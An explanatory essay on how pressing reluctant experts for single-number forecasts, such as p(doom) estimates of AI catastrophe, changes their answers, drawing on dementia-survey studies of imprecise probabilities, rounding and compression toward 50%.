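# How Forcing Reluctant Experts to Give Numbers Changes Their Forecasts

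## What forcing a number means, and why some experts resist

Expert elicitation means asking specialists how likely they think an uncertain event is, or when they expect it, and recording their answers in a form other people can use. Governments and researchers use it when there are too few past events for ordinary statistics, as with the long-run effects of climate change, the intentions of a foreign government or the consequences of AI systems more capable than people. The recorded answer is very often a single percentage. Some specialists would rather give a range, a verbal judgement or no answer at all, and what gets recorded then depends partly on how the questioner treats that preference.

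In July 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, for his p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hassabis said he had no such number because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He did say that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible, and that it was "hugely uncertain" what the technology would be able to do, how fast it would take off and how controllable it would be. Fridman did not press him for a number and next asked whether human misuse or AI itself was the greater worry.

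Fridman wanted a point probability, a single number such as 10% for the chance of an event. A range answer gives a lower and an upper number instead. For example, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 1–10% in AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*. Some people who give a range can also pick a best estimate, the value they find most representative. Others cannot, because no single number represents what they believe. Philosophers and statisticians call such a belief an imprecise probability and model it with a set or interval of numbers. A person's answer may not show whether their belief is imprecise, because a cautious person with an exact belief may give a range, and a person with a very vague belief may say "10%" without hesitation.

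A forced answer is a number that someone gives because the questioner or the response format (percent, odds, range, words, a year) allowed nothing else. Whether forcing does damage depends on what the number is for. The usual standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who says 20% a hundred times is well calibrated at 20% if the event happens about twenty of those times. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which people state probabilities more extreme, or ranges narrower, than their accuracy warrants. Calibration cannot be judged from a single forecast, which matters a great deal for events that can happen only once.

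### Kinds of pressure

Fridman applied hardly any pressure. A web survey with a required field applies more, because the page will not advance until the respondent types a number between 0 and 100. An expert who has no number can close the window or type something to get past. In the resulting spreadsheet, a 50 typed out of impatience looks the same as a 50 that took an hour of thought. If the field is optional, the expert can skip it, which survey researchers call item non-response, and the missing answer is at least visible in the data.

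Sometimes the expert gives a range and the interviewer turns it into a single number. The midpoint of Hilton's 1–10% is 5.5%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends) is about 3.2%. The geometric mean is a natural choice when the ends differ by a factor of ten, but both figures are defensible, and one is over 70% larger than the other. AI Impacts left the range alone. If it had picked a single number, the distortion would have entered after Hilton answered, so studying Hilton's psychology would not have revealed it.

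Journalists and podcast hosts can press for a number by asking again. Liron Shapira asks guests on his interview show Doom Debates "What's your P(Doom)?" near the start. In an episode with the streamer Destiny, who is not an AI expert, Shapira returned to the question towards the end of the hour to see whether Destiny's figure had changed. Refusing is more awkward the second time. But by then the guest has also heard an hour of the host's arguments, so a number given only at the end may reflect persuasion as well as pressure.

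Forecasting tournaments that score only numbers are in one sense the strictest setting, since a participant who thinks a question deserves no number gets no credit for saying so. But people choose to enter tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected probabilities from over a hundred people, some of them specialists in particular risks and others "superforecasters" who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. Anyone who found the exercise absurd could decline to take part. The strictest rule therefore probably applies to the least reluctant people, so a finding that tournament participants cope well with numbers is weak evidence about someone like Hassabis.

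### Why experts resist

Reluctance has several causes, and they damage the forced number in different ways.

Some people have not made up their minds. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained that he had agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety, while admitting "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it". If someone in that position were forced to give a percentage, they would be making it up on the spot. They would probably give a different number a week later, drift easily towards whatever figure the questioner last mentioned, and settle on 50% or another round number.

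Hassabis gives a different reason. Someone can have thought about a risk for decades and still hold a belief too vague for one number. A forced answer from such an expert need not be wrong, since it will probably fall within the range they would accept. But it omits the width of that range, and the choice of a point within it is more or less arbitrary. If two experts would both accept anything from 5% to 30%, one might report 10% and the other 25%, and a reader would see a disagreement where there is none.

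Experts may also differ on which event they are forecasting. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Fridman described it as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, which does not mention AI. The choice of event can change the answer considerably. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports that the specialists in the 2022 tournament gave 6% for human extinction by 2100 but 20% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If respondents each assume a definition without stating it, their forced answers will vary for reasons unrelated to how worried they are. Unlike vagueness of belief,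 this problem should shrink once the questioner defines the event properly, so it is fairly easy to test for.

Other experts have a number but do not want to say it publicly. In September 2026 the public discovered that AI researchers put percentages on human extinction, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the result as "an online panic". In 2024, Demis Hassabis declined to give the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a figure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought this was plausibly smart public relations, given how people react to a particular p(doom) (*Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*). A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled a 2020 survey of researchers on AI alignment and long-term strategy, and feeling uneasy about answering 65% when reputable colleagues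 would probably say 10%. The commenter gave their true figures anyway, in what they believed was an anonymous survey. A less stubborn respondent, or one whose name was attached, might have moved their answer closer to the respectable one. If experts do this, their forecasts should be biased towards whatever their audience finds normal, and their signed answers should differ from their anonymous ones.

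Finally, some people object on principle that a probability should rest on data or a model, and that without either it is a guess made to look scientific. Jake Gold, a software engineer, raised this objection in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Gold pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one, yet most non-technical people hear such a figure as an expert estimate. Two days later, the journalist Amanda Shendruk made the same complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), writing that the figure "sounds scientific". Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, calls any estimate a wild guess but has also told interviewers that doom is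 much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, so the objection evidently does not stop a person from ranking risks.

People with this objection may type a protest answer such as 0 or 50. More often, probably, they leave, which biases the sample rather than anyone's answer. This happens in the lists of p(doom) figures that circulate online. A commenter on *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, objected that its list left out people who give lower figures or refuse to give any. bardoonii, who compiled the list, conceded the point. The list drew on podcasts about AI safety, where LeCun, Andrew Ng and others who reject the framing seldom appear, and when they do, they dispute the premise and give no number.

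The motives mix, and an outsider cannot easily separate them. Hassabis does give numbers on some questions. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away, down from the three to five years he had been giving earlier in the year. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. One reading is that he knows more about the pace of research than about its consequences, so a narrow range is honest for the timing but would be false precision for the consequences. A less charitable reading is that predicting a date helps a laboratory, while estimating the risk of death does not. Fame and seniority do not determine whether an expert will give a number either, since the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving opened *We Won't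 Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) by volunteering "about a 50% chance" that everyone dies.

### "Numbers should come from numbers"

The most careful version of the principled objection comes, unexpectedly, from a committed Bayesian (someone who holds that rational belief follows the laws of probability). In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts that people whose bets violate those laws are open to a "Dutch book", a set of wagers that each look fair and together guarantee a loss. But he argues that it does not follow that people should try to obey the laws by putting figures on their feelings. A fielder running for a ball does better with trained reflexes than with a spoken probability distribution over landing spots. Similarly, a gut feeling may work well inside the mental processes that normally use it but badly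 once its owner has translated it into "one in a thousand", because events people describe that way do not happen one time in a thousand. His rule is that "Numbers should come from numbers", meaning that people should not put a judgement in numerical form if the procedure that produced it was not numerical.

Yudkowsky's example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks had argued that the physics papers declaring it safe might contain an error, and that if they did, nobody knew what might happen. Yudkowsky accepted this. But the speaker then estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theory, model or calculations were wrong and, if they were, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine would destroy the world. Multiplied together, these give at least one in a million. Yudkowsky objected that the figures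 made very shaky reasoning look authoritative and distracted from the general question of whether to ban every experiment whose safety argument might contain a mistake. He thought they also gave the false impression that another physics paper could lower the risk and change the decision, when the same doubt would apply to that paper too.

Yudkowsky concedes that translating a feeling into a number can expose inconsistencies, including the conjunction fallacy, in which a person rates two things happening together as likelier than one of them alone. He also concedes that well-founded figures of any kind are better than vague feelings. He even puts a 75% probability on his own guess about what the conference speakers would have argued had the earlier physics papers been different, a few paragraphs before remarking how silly "40%" and "70%" would look in his writing. The 75% is probably a joke,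 but it still gives the reader a rough idea of how confident he is, which "I suspect" would not have done.

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for events that do not repeat. He imagines an expert team reporting that a Mars landing by 2050 is "very unlikely". A Pluto landing and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy are also very unlikely, so the listener has to keep asking questions to learn how unlikely the team means. Percentages work like a hundred such phrases ranked in a fixed order. Alexander also argues that people who give a number are not claiming knowledge they lack. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin that someone has biased in an unknown direction, because the figure describes the balance between outcomes and not how much the speaker knows. A listener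 who wants to know how much thought went into the figure can ask.

Alexander also has some evidence. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, might say that an impeachment is 17% likely, and events the group rates at 17% happen about 17% of the time. The number comes from human judgement, often without a formal model, yet it works as a probability should. This is a real problem for the strict reading of Yudkowsky's rule, but less of one for the narrower claim about calibration, because Samotsvety's members practise constantly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a comparable record on extinction. Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars or politics, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held view.

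The advice to ask what a forecaster means works in conversation, but forced answers usually reach readers in tables. If forty people in a survey table answer 50%, the reader can't tell that ten meant "evenly balanced" and thirty meant "no idea". Alexander's further claim, that a person with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. If the outcomes are instead extinction, collapse without extinction, and neither, the same reasoning seems to give each a probability of one third.

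Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends numbers on other grounds. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he argues that policy debates already assume these risks are big enough to matter, but that participants rarely state where they start from, and that disagreement is much harder to discuss without "a reference set of probabilities". His best example is a follow-up project with 22 people, one group worried about AI and the other sceptical. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet the groups gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the human population, they gave 40% and 30%. The groups disagreed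 largely about timing, and they might have argued for years without finding that out if they had only called themselves "worried" and "not worried".

Karger's argument needs only that people turn their beliefs into numbers in roughly the same way. It does not need the numbers to be accurate, and Karger does not claim they are, but writes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The assumption that people convert beliefs similarly seems safe for a 250-fold gap. It is much less safe for 40% against 30%, because two people with identical vague beliefs could produce that difference by rounding differently. The replies therefore succeed against the rule as Yudkowsky states it, but they do not settle his empirical worry that, when an unpractised person judges a rare event, the number may be worse than the feeling it replaced.

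### How anyone could tell

The most direct way to measure the effect of forcing would be to compare the expert's forced answer with what they believed before anyone pressed them, but nobody can observe that earlier belief. If Fridman had insisted and Hassabis had said 10%, no listener could have told whether Hassabis already held that opinion, formed it on the spot, or just gave a number to end the conversation. Researchers have three indirect ways to get around this problem.

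An interviewer can ask the same person twice, in different forms. *n=3 AI Risk Quick Math and Reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes an informal version of this with two acquaintances, a machine learning engineer and a businesswoman. Each first said some variant of "not very likely". Asked for odds, they said 10% and 15%. Yudkowsky ran a similar test on himself about the risk that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him more, which suggests that he put the collider's risk below one in a million. But he also doubted that he could make a million equally confident statements and be wrong only once, which suggests a higher one.

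Comparing one person's answers in different formats shows directly how they differ, without assuming that two groups of people are alike. It cannot show which answer is closer to what the person believes. The earlier answer also affects the later one, because people like to appear consistent and have had longer to think. Randomizing the order of the formats helps to reveal this effect but does not remove it.

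Alternatively, researchers can assign people to formats at random, so that one group must give a percentage while another may give a range or skip the question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the format. Researchers can also estimate how people who would have skipped answer when forced. Let *s* be the share who skip when skipping is allowed, *A* the average answer of those who do not skip, and *F* the average when everyone must answer. If the option to skip does not change what the willing respondents say, then *F* = (1 − *s*)*A* + *sR*, where *R* is the average forced answer of the reluctant. Rearranged, *R* = (*F* − (1 − *s*)*A*) / *s*. With invented figures, if 30% skip, the willing average 15%, and the forced group averages 20%, then the reluctant average about 32% when forced.

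Random assignment, however, shows only average differences between groups. It cannot show how any particular person's answer changed or which format is right. The comparison also becomes unreliable if reluctant people in the compulsory group abandon the survey, because the groups are then no longer alike. Eminent experts are few and busy, and those with the strongest objections are the least likely to enrol, so little of the evidence comes from experts who were both reluctant and randomly assigned.

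The only way to tell whether forced numbers are any good is to score them against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, and lower scores are better. If people assigned to give percentages score better than people whose words or ranges a researcher later converted to percentages, the forced percentages were more useful. They may still differ from what the forecasters believed, since a forced answer can be accurate by luck or because the pressure made someone think harder.

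The larger difficulty is that scoring forecasts requires many resolved questions, particularly when the probabilities are small. In the 2022 tournament the specialists put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. A hundred comparable, independent questions should produce about six events if the specialists were right and about one if the superforecasters were, which is enough to begin to tell which group was more accurate. Extinction is only one question, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) calls the waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is human extinction. Tetlock is now part of a project that also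 forecasts smaller AI disasters, starting at losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and those forecasts will resolve. How far a good record on them supports the same forecaster's extinction figure depends on whether the two kinds of judgement draw on the same skill, which cannot be determined from the smaller disasters.

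## How a vague belief becomes a single percentage

An expert with a vague belief might accept any figure from 5% to 30%. To give a single percentage, they have to choose a value in that range, say 17%. They will probably round it to 15% or 20%, because 17% sounds more exact than they feel. If the range seems too wide to choose from, they may say 50% to mean that they have no idea. An unsure expert may also choose a number closer to the middle of the scale, and so give a small probability as larger than they would have after more thought.

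Most of the evidence on these steps comes from members of the public. The fullest study asked older Americans about dementia.

### Recovering the range

The US Health and Retirement Study is a national survey of people aged 50 and over that began in 1992. Since 2002, each two-yearly round has included 25 to 35 questions about the percent chance of some future event. Respondents may say they don't know, but if they offer a range, interviewers are told to ask for a single value, so some of the survey's numbers are forced answers.

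For *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), the economists Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari added questions to the 2016 round to find out what lay behind such numbers. They drew a random subsample of 1,293 participants who had no dementia diagnosis and did not live in a nursing home, then dropped 38 whose answers were illogical, leaving 1,255. In the main question, respondents gave the percent chance that they would develop dementia in the future. Dementia suited the purpose because doctors had online tools for estimating a healthy person's risk of heart disease or breast cancer, but nothing similar for dementia.

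When a respondent gave a number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact, or rounded or approximate. Those who called it exact went on to the next question. The interviewer asked the others to try again without rounding and told them they could give a range if they were uncertain, such as "less than 20 percent" or "between 30 and 40 percent". Respondents who said "don't know" because they felt unsure of the chances could also give a range. Respondents who opened with a range had to say which single value they would give if they had to choose one.

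The table groups people by their answers to the follow-up questions, first for the whole sample and then by initial answer. The last column includes those whose initial answer was a range or "don't know".

| After the follow-up | Everyone (1,255) | First said 0% (206) | First said 50% (233) | Any other first answer (816) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number was exact | 34.8% | 73.3% | 27.9% | 27.1% |
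| First number was rounded, second was a single number | 14.3% | 8.3% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| Imprecise probability | 46.5% | 15.5% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Could not be classified | 4.4% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Nearly half the sample therefore held an imprecise probability. The median range was 20 points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. Yet nearly four in five of the people with imprecise probabilities had first given a single number, so willingness to give a percentage is poor evidence of an exact belief. Only 6.5% of the sample first gave a range, and roughly 3% said "don't know" because they were unsure of the chances, so the study contains few people who were reluctant in the way Hassabis was.

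More educated respondents were more likely to hold imprecise probabilities, and among those who gave ranges, people with higher cognition scores gave ranges almost seven points wider, so imprecision is not a sign of muddled thinking. Exact answers were often hard to defend. Of the people who called their first number exact, 35% had said 0%, although the medical estimates that Giustinelli and colleagues collected put the chance that an older person without dementia will develop it at between 14% and 37%.

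Imprecision also depended on what people were asked to consider. Before the dementia question, the researchers randomly assigned each respondent a question about either buying long-term-care insurance or entering a nursing home. On the insurance question, 42% had imprecise probabilities. That fell to 17% when respondents were told to suppose that they would certainly develop dementia, and to 25% when told to suppose that they would not. On the nursing-home question, the share fell from 46% to 25% and 27%, respectively. These drops probably weren't mainly due to fatigue, or to respondents learning that "exact" ended the questioning sooner, because the share had not fallen between the opening question and the dementia question that followed it. Much of the vagueness seems to have come from not knowing whether they would develop dementia.

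### Choosing a point inside the range

Of the 442 people who gave a number first and a range afterwards, about 31% gave a range that excluded their own number, so the number did not summarise the range. For 15% of the 442, the number was more than ten points outside the range. The number fell outside the range for 40% of people whose range was at most ten points wide, and for 23% of those whose range was wider than twenty points. Only 11% had chosen the exact midpoint, so an analyst who treats a forced answer as the centre of an unstated range will usually be wrong.

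The result was very different when people gave a range first and then had to pick a point. Over 90% of these 78 people picked a point inside their range, and they did so about as often with narrow ranges as with wide ones.

The likely reason is that someone who has to give a number straight away may report a first reaction, then change it after a moment's thought. Someone who has just said "between 10 and 30 percent" can instead look for a representative value within those limits, and would contradict themselves by choosing 45%. If so, experts should give their range before anyone asks for a best estimate, so that the range and the number at least describe the same belief.

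The comparison is only suggestive because people were not randomly assigned to an order. The 78 chose to give a range even though the question asked for a number, so they may have had an unusually clear range in mind. They had also learned from the preceding question that a range was acceptable. Giustinelli and colleagues note that a randomised design could test the effect of order but would leave fewer people to answer each version.

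The interviewer's examples may also have contributed to the mismatch. They were "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent", which are 20, 10 and 20 points wide. In the working-paper version, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) report that 28% of the people who moved from a number to a range gave one exactly 10 points wide, and 33% gave one exactly 20 points wide. People who think in round numbers would produce many such widths anyway. But if someone first said 30% and then borrowed "less than 20 percent" because it was the first example they heard, they would seem to have changed their belief. People whose final range was 0–20% had first said 21% on average, just above that range.

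The forced numbers may also have carried less information than the ranges. Among people without long-term-care insurance who held a precise probability of dementia, the stated chance of buying insurance rose by 0.15 points for each extra point of dementia risk. Among those with imprecise probabilities, the first number had no such relationship with insurance plans, with an estimate of −0.02. Using the top of their ranges instead gave an estimate between 0.12 and 0.19. The standard errors are 0.07 to 0.08, so the difference could easily be chance, and people may not carry out their stated plans. Still, the result is what one would expect if people act on a range that their first number represents badly.

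### Rounding

In surveys like this one, answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10, and above all at 0, 50 and 100. Manski and Molinari, in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, and its extent varied by person and topic. They suggested that people may round an exact probability to keep the conversation simple, or may round because they only partly know what they think. Answers to the 2016 follow-up questions included both kinds of people. About 30% of those who ended with a single number said they had rounded at first, and many others who had rounded turned out to have a range in mind.

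Several answers from the same person can show how coarsely that person rounds. If a respondent answers thirty questions using only 0, 50 and 100, a 50 might stand for anything from 25% to 75%. A 50 from someone whose answers also include 12 and 37 probably means something close to 50%. Manski and Molinari proposed inferring each person's rounding habit in this way and then treating every reported number as an interval whose width depends on that habit. This method needs many answers per person, and a list of p(doom) figures usually has only one.

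People also round differently at different points on the scale. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, analysed the survey's rounds from 2002 to 2014. About half the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite. Individual habits were fairly stable between rounds. The finer answers near the ends are mildly reassuring for rare events, because someone who does not distinguish 42% from 45% may still distinguish 2% from 5%.

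Rounding by a few points distorts a forecast more when the probability is near zero. Rounding 42% to 40% hardly changes the forecast, but rounding 2% to 5% makes the event sound two and a half times as likely. If experts must answer in whole percentages, someone who thinks the probability is 0.3% has to say either 0%, which means impossible, or 1%, which is more than three times their estimate. Asking for odds avoids this problem.

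Asking people to try again removed some of the rounding. Of the 180 respondents who had rounded and then gave a second single number, about a third repeated their first number. The researchers classified 36% as moving to a finer kind of number, such as from 50 to another multiple of ten, and 12% as moving to a coarser one. The share who answered 50% fell from 31% to 15%.

### What people mean by 50%

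Some people may answer 50 because they have no idea, rather than because they are rounding an estimate. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, describe surveys that asked people to estimate the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Too many respondents said 50, which produced a "blip" in the distribution. In two studies, the blip vanished when respondents could choose from a scale with the options written out, so the open-ended format seems to have caused it. They concluded that some people had used the number as the phrase "fifty–fifty", to say that they had no idea. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) likewise describes people who write "50" for that phrase without meaning 50%.

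People sometimes say 50% when they mean "I don't know", and the economists Enke and Graeber think Barack Obama did so in April 2011. In *Cognitive uncertainty*, a column on the economics site VoxEU, they recount that intelligence officers put the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad at anywhere from 30% to 95%. The midpoint of that range is 62.5%, but Obama replied, "This is 50:50", and compared it to a coin flip.

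People who answered 50% about dementia did not have vaguer beliefs than other respondents, although they should have if 50% usually meant "I don't know". When the interviewer allowed a range, 48% of them had an imprecise probability, compared with 54% of those whose first answer was neither 0 nor 50, a group that includes everyone who opened with a range or "don't know". The median range was 20 points wide in both groups. Giustinelli and colleagues conclude that their data are inconsistent with 50% signalling extreme vagueness.

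The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A 50% chance of dying from breast cancer is far too high for almost anyone, so such answers stand out. A 50% chance of dementia is only somewhat above the medical estimates, and many people could mean it more or less literally. Participants in the Health and Retirement Study had also answered percent-chance questions before, and some who use "fifty–fifty" as a phrase may learn to stop. A person with no idea who is invited to give a range may also say something like "40 to 60", as another way of saying fifty–fifty, instead of giving a wide range. The width of a range would then be a poor test of ignorance.

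Both sets of results imply that readers should not take a 50% literally. Only 28% of the people who gave that answer about dementia called it exact. *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) also found that most 50s were gross roundings, as were many other multiples of ten. But the dementia results are evidence against trusting a 50 less than a 30 or a 40. Anyone who deletes the 50s from a survey on the assumption that they mean "don't know" will discard some considered answers and keep many vague ones given as other numbers.

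### Do first answers drift toward the middle?

Giustinelli and colleagues also report that people's first answers overstate small chances and understate large ones. They grouped people by their second answer and averaged each group's first answers. Among those who gave a single number both times, the eight people whose second answer was 0% had first said 16% on average, and the twelve whose second answer was 80% had first said 62% on average. People who gave ranges showed a similar pattern when the researchers compared their first number with the bottom of their later range.

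This looks like compression toward the middle, the tendency of unsure people to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. But that interpretation depends on the researchers' assumption that the second answer is the true belief and the first is an error-prone report of it. They say they cannot be certain of this.

Random error in the second answer would produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone in a group believes 20% and says 20% at first. On the second attempt, half say 10% and half say 30%, at random. An analyst who groups them by second answer will conclude that the people at 10% first overstated a small chance and the people at 30% first understated a larger one, even though every first answer matched the person's belief exactly. The effect is unavoidable at the ends of the scale, because a person whose second answer is 0% cannot have started any lower.

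Among the 180 people who gave two single numbers, first answers were slightly more spread out than second ones. The lowest tenth of first answers were at 1% or below, while the lowest tenth of second answers extended up to 10%. The highest tenth began at 70% both times. This gives some reason to suspect noise, because first answers would be closer together if they were simply compressed versions of the second ones. Extra noise in the first answers could still hide real compression, but the dementia data do not establish it, and the groups at the extremes are tiny. Experiments in which the researcher knows the right answer provide better evidence.

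### The compression model

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, ran such experiments with more than 3,000 people online. They start from the idea that a person who finds a question hard begins with a default, the answer they would give without thinking about it, and then adjusts toward the answer that their information supports. The harder they find the question, the less they adjust. In simple notation, the average answer is

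*stated = k × belief + (1 − k) × default*

Here *k* ranges from 0, where the person ignores their belief and reports the default, to 1, where they report their belief unchanged. "Belief" in this formula means the probability that the person would reach if they handled all their information correctly, which they may never have consciously had in mind.

In one experiment, 500 participants saw two bags of red and blue balls. They knew what each bag contained and how likely a computer was to pick each one. The computer picked a bag and showed them one or more balls drawn from it. Participants then stated the probability that it had picked a particular bag. Probability theory gives one correct answer, so the researchers could measure errors directly. Participants also said how certain they were that the best possible answer was within one percentage point of theirs.

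Less certain people gave more compressed answers. When the correct probability rose by 10 points, answers rose by about 7 points among participants who reported no uncertainty (*k* ≈ 0.7) and by about 5 points among those who were 50% uncertain (*k* ≈ 0.5). Enke and Graeber estimated the default at 52%, close to the middle of the scale.

One test of whether difficulty causes the compression gave some randomly chosen participants a second set of problems with the percentages written as calculations, such as 7 × 6 ÷ 2 − 11 for 10%. Reported uncertainty rose by 48% and answers moved closer to the middle, although the correct answers had not changed. This is much stronger evidence of causation than the correlation alone.

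Another task was closer to real forecasting. A thousand participants estimated the chance that $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be worth less than a stated amount a year later. The researchers compared these forecasts with how often such returns had occurred between 1980 and 2018. Again, uncertain people overstated the chance of outcomes that had been rare and understated the chance of common ones. The benchmark is weaker here because a return's past frequency may differ from its probability next year, and a participant may have had good reason to depart from it.

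Suppose that an expert's information supports a 2% chance of some event, that their default is 50%, and that *k* is 0.8. The formula gives

*stated = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 1.6% + 10% = 11.6%*

The expert's belief of 2% contributes only 1.6 points to the answer of 11.6%, and the default contributes the other 10. The stated chance is nearly six times what it should be. If the expert's information had supported 40%, the answer would have been 42%, an error few people would notice.

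Forecasts of rare events are distorted most, because the default adds the same 10 points whatever the belief is. With these values, no average answer can fall below 10%. Beliefs of 0.1%, 1% and 6% would come out as 10.1%, 10.8% and 14.8%, so although the highest belief is sixty times the lowest, the highest answer would be less than 50% higher than the lowest. Someone deciding whether to spend money on preventing the event would think the three experts nearly agreed. Estimating the beliefs from the stated figures is also risky, because a small mistake about *k* can turn a 1% belief into 5% or 0%.

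The formula describes an average, which different individual behaviour can produce. Enke and Graeber point out that it would also fit people who sometimes answer at random. In the example, everyone might say about 12%, or four people in five might say exactly 2% while the fifth picks a number at random between 0 and 100. The mean is 11.6% either way, but in the second case the median stays at about 2% and most individual answers are good.

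How far the model applies to experts judging a rare catastrophe depends on *k* and the default, and neither is well known. Participants in the task with the bags could see when the evidence was lopsided, and they felt more certain when the correct answer was close to 0% or 100%, which should weaken the compression there. The stock-market forecasters did not feel more certain at the extremes, and an expert judging an unprecedented event is probably in a position more like theirs.

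Enke and Graeber have no general theory of what sets the default. It might depend on the number of outcomes listed in the question, with three outcomes suggesting one third each, but their results were mixed when they increased the number from two to ten. The default might also be a figure the expert has recently heard. If it were 10% instead of 50%, the 2% belief in the example would become 3.6%. Some people's answers are clearly pulled little, if at all, toward 50%. The sceptics in Karger's follow-up project put the risk from AI at 0.1%, which the formula allows with a 50% default only if *k* is at least 0.998.

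## Whether moving from words to numbers changes the judgement itself

An analyst who thinks a coup is "unlikely" and has to give a percentage may pick the number that matches the word. In that case, requiring a number does little harm beyond the rounding described above. But the request may also make the analyst think differently, for instance by counting past coups, and reach a different conclusion. Experiments comparing words with numbers have found both effects, and their results conflict on which format makes people more overconfident.

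### Where the format made little difference

In the 1980s, Zimmer argued that people reason better about uncertainty in words than in numbers. People talked about uncertainty long before probability theory appeared in the seventeenth century, so Zimmer thought that asking them for numbers pushes them into a more laborious and bias-prone way of thinking. In one of his studies, soldiers answered political science questions and rated in words how likely they were to be right. Zimmer concluded that they were less overconfident than people who use numbers. In *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, Wallsten and Budescu (1995) describe their own attempts to test this claim with a richer vocabulary and closely matched numerical answers.

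In the most relevant experiment, Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) gave people statements about geography, demography and history, half of them true, and asked how confident they were in each. Participants answered in words in one session and in numbers in another. They chose their own phrases and indicated which probabilities each phrase covered, so the researchers could score each phrase by what that person meant. Accuracy was almost identical in the two formats under each of three payment schemes.

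People used the middle category more often with numbers than with words. Outside that category, they were more overconfident with words, the opposite of what Zimmer had claimed. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that the two differences may be connected. Someone with only a vague leaning can say 50%, which they can defend equally well whatever the answer turns out to be, while a phrase lets them express the leaning. Because the researchers left out the middle category when they measured overconfidence, the numerical answers may have looked better than they were.

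Equal accuracy on average counts against the idea that numbers generally make judgement worse. It does not prove that the numbers were translations of the verbal judgements, because experts can answer each question differently in the two formats and still score the same overall.

Wallsten and Budescu also report a survey of 442 students, 65% of whom preferred to express uncertainty to others in words, while 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. Those who preferred words tended to switch to numbers when their opinion rested on solid evidence or the occasion was important. An expert who resists giving a percentage and a questioner who insists on one may therefore both be acting on common preferences.

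### Where numbers changed the answer

Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, compared answers like "very likely" with answers like "80% chance" in three experiments. The verbal answers changed more when the researchers changed how they presented a situation. They were also better predictors of which uncertain option people would prefer and what they intended to do. Windschitl and Wells concluded that asking for a number tends to make people reason deliberately and by rules, while asking for words lets them rely more on intuition.

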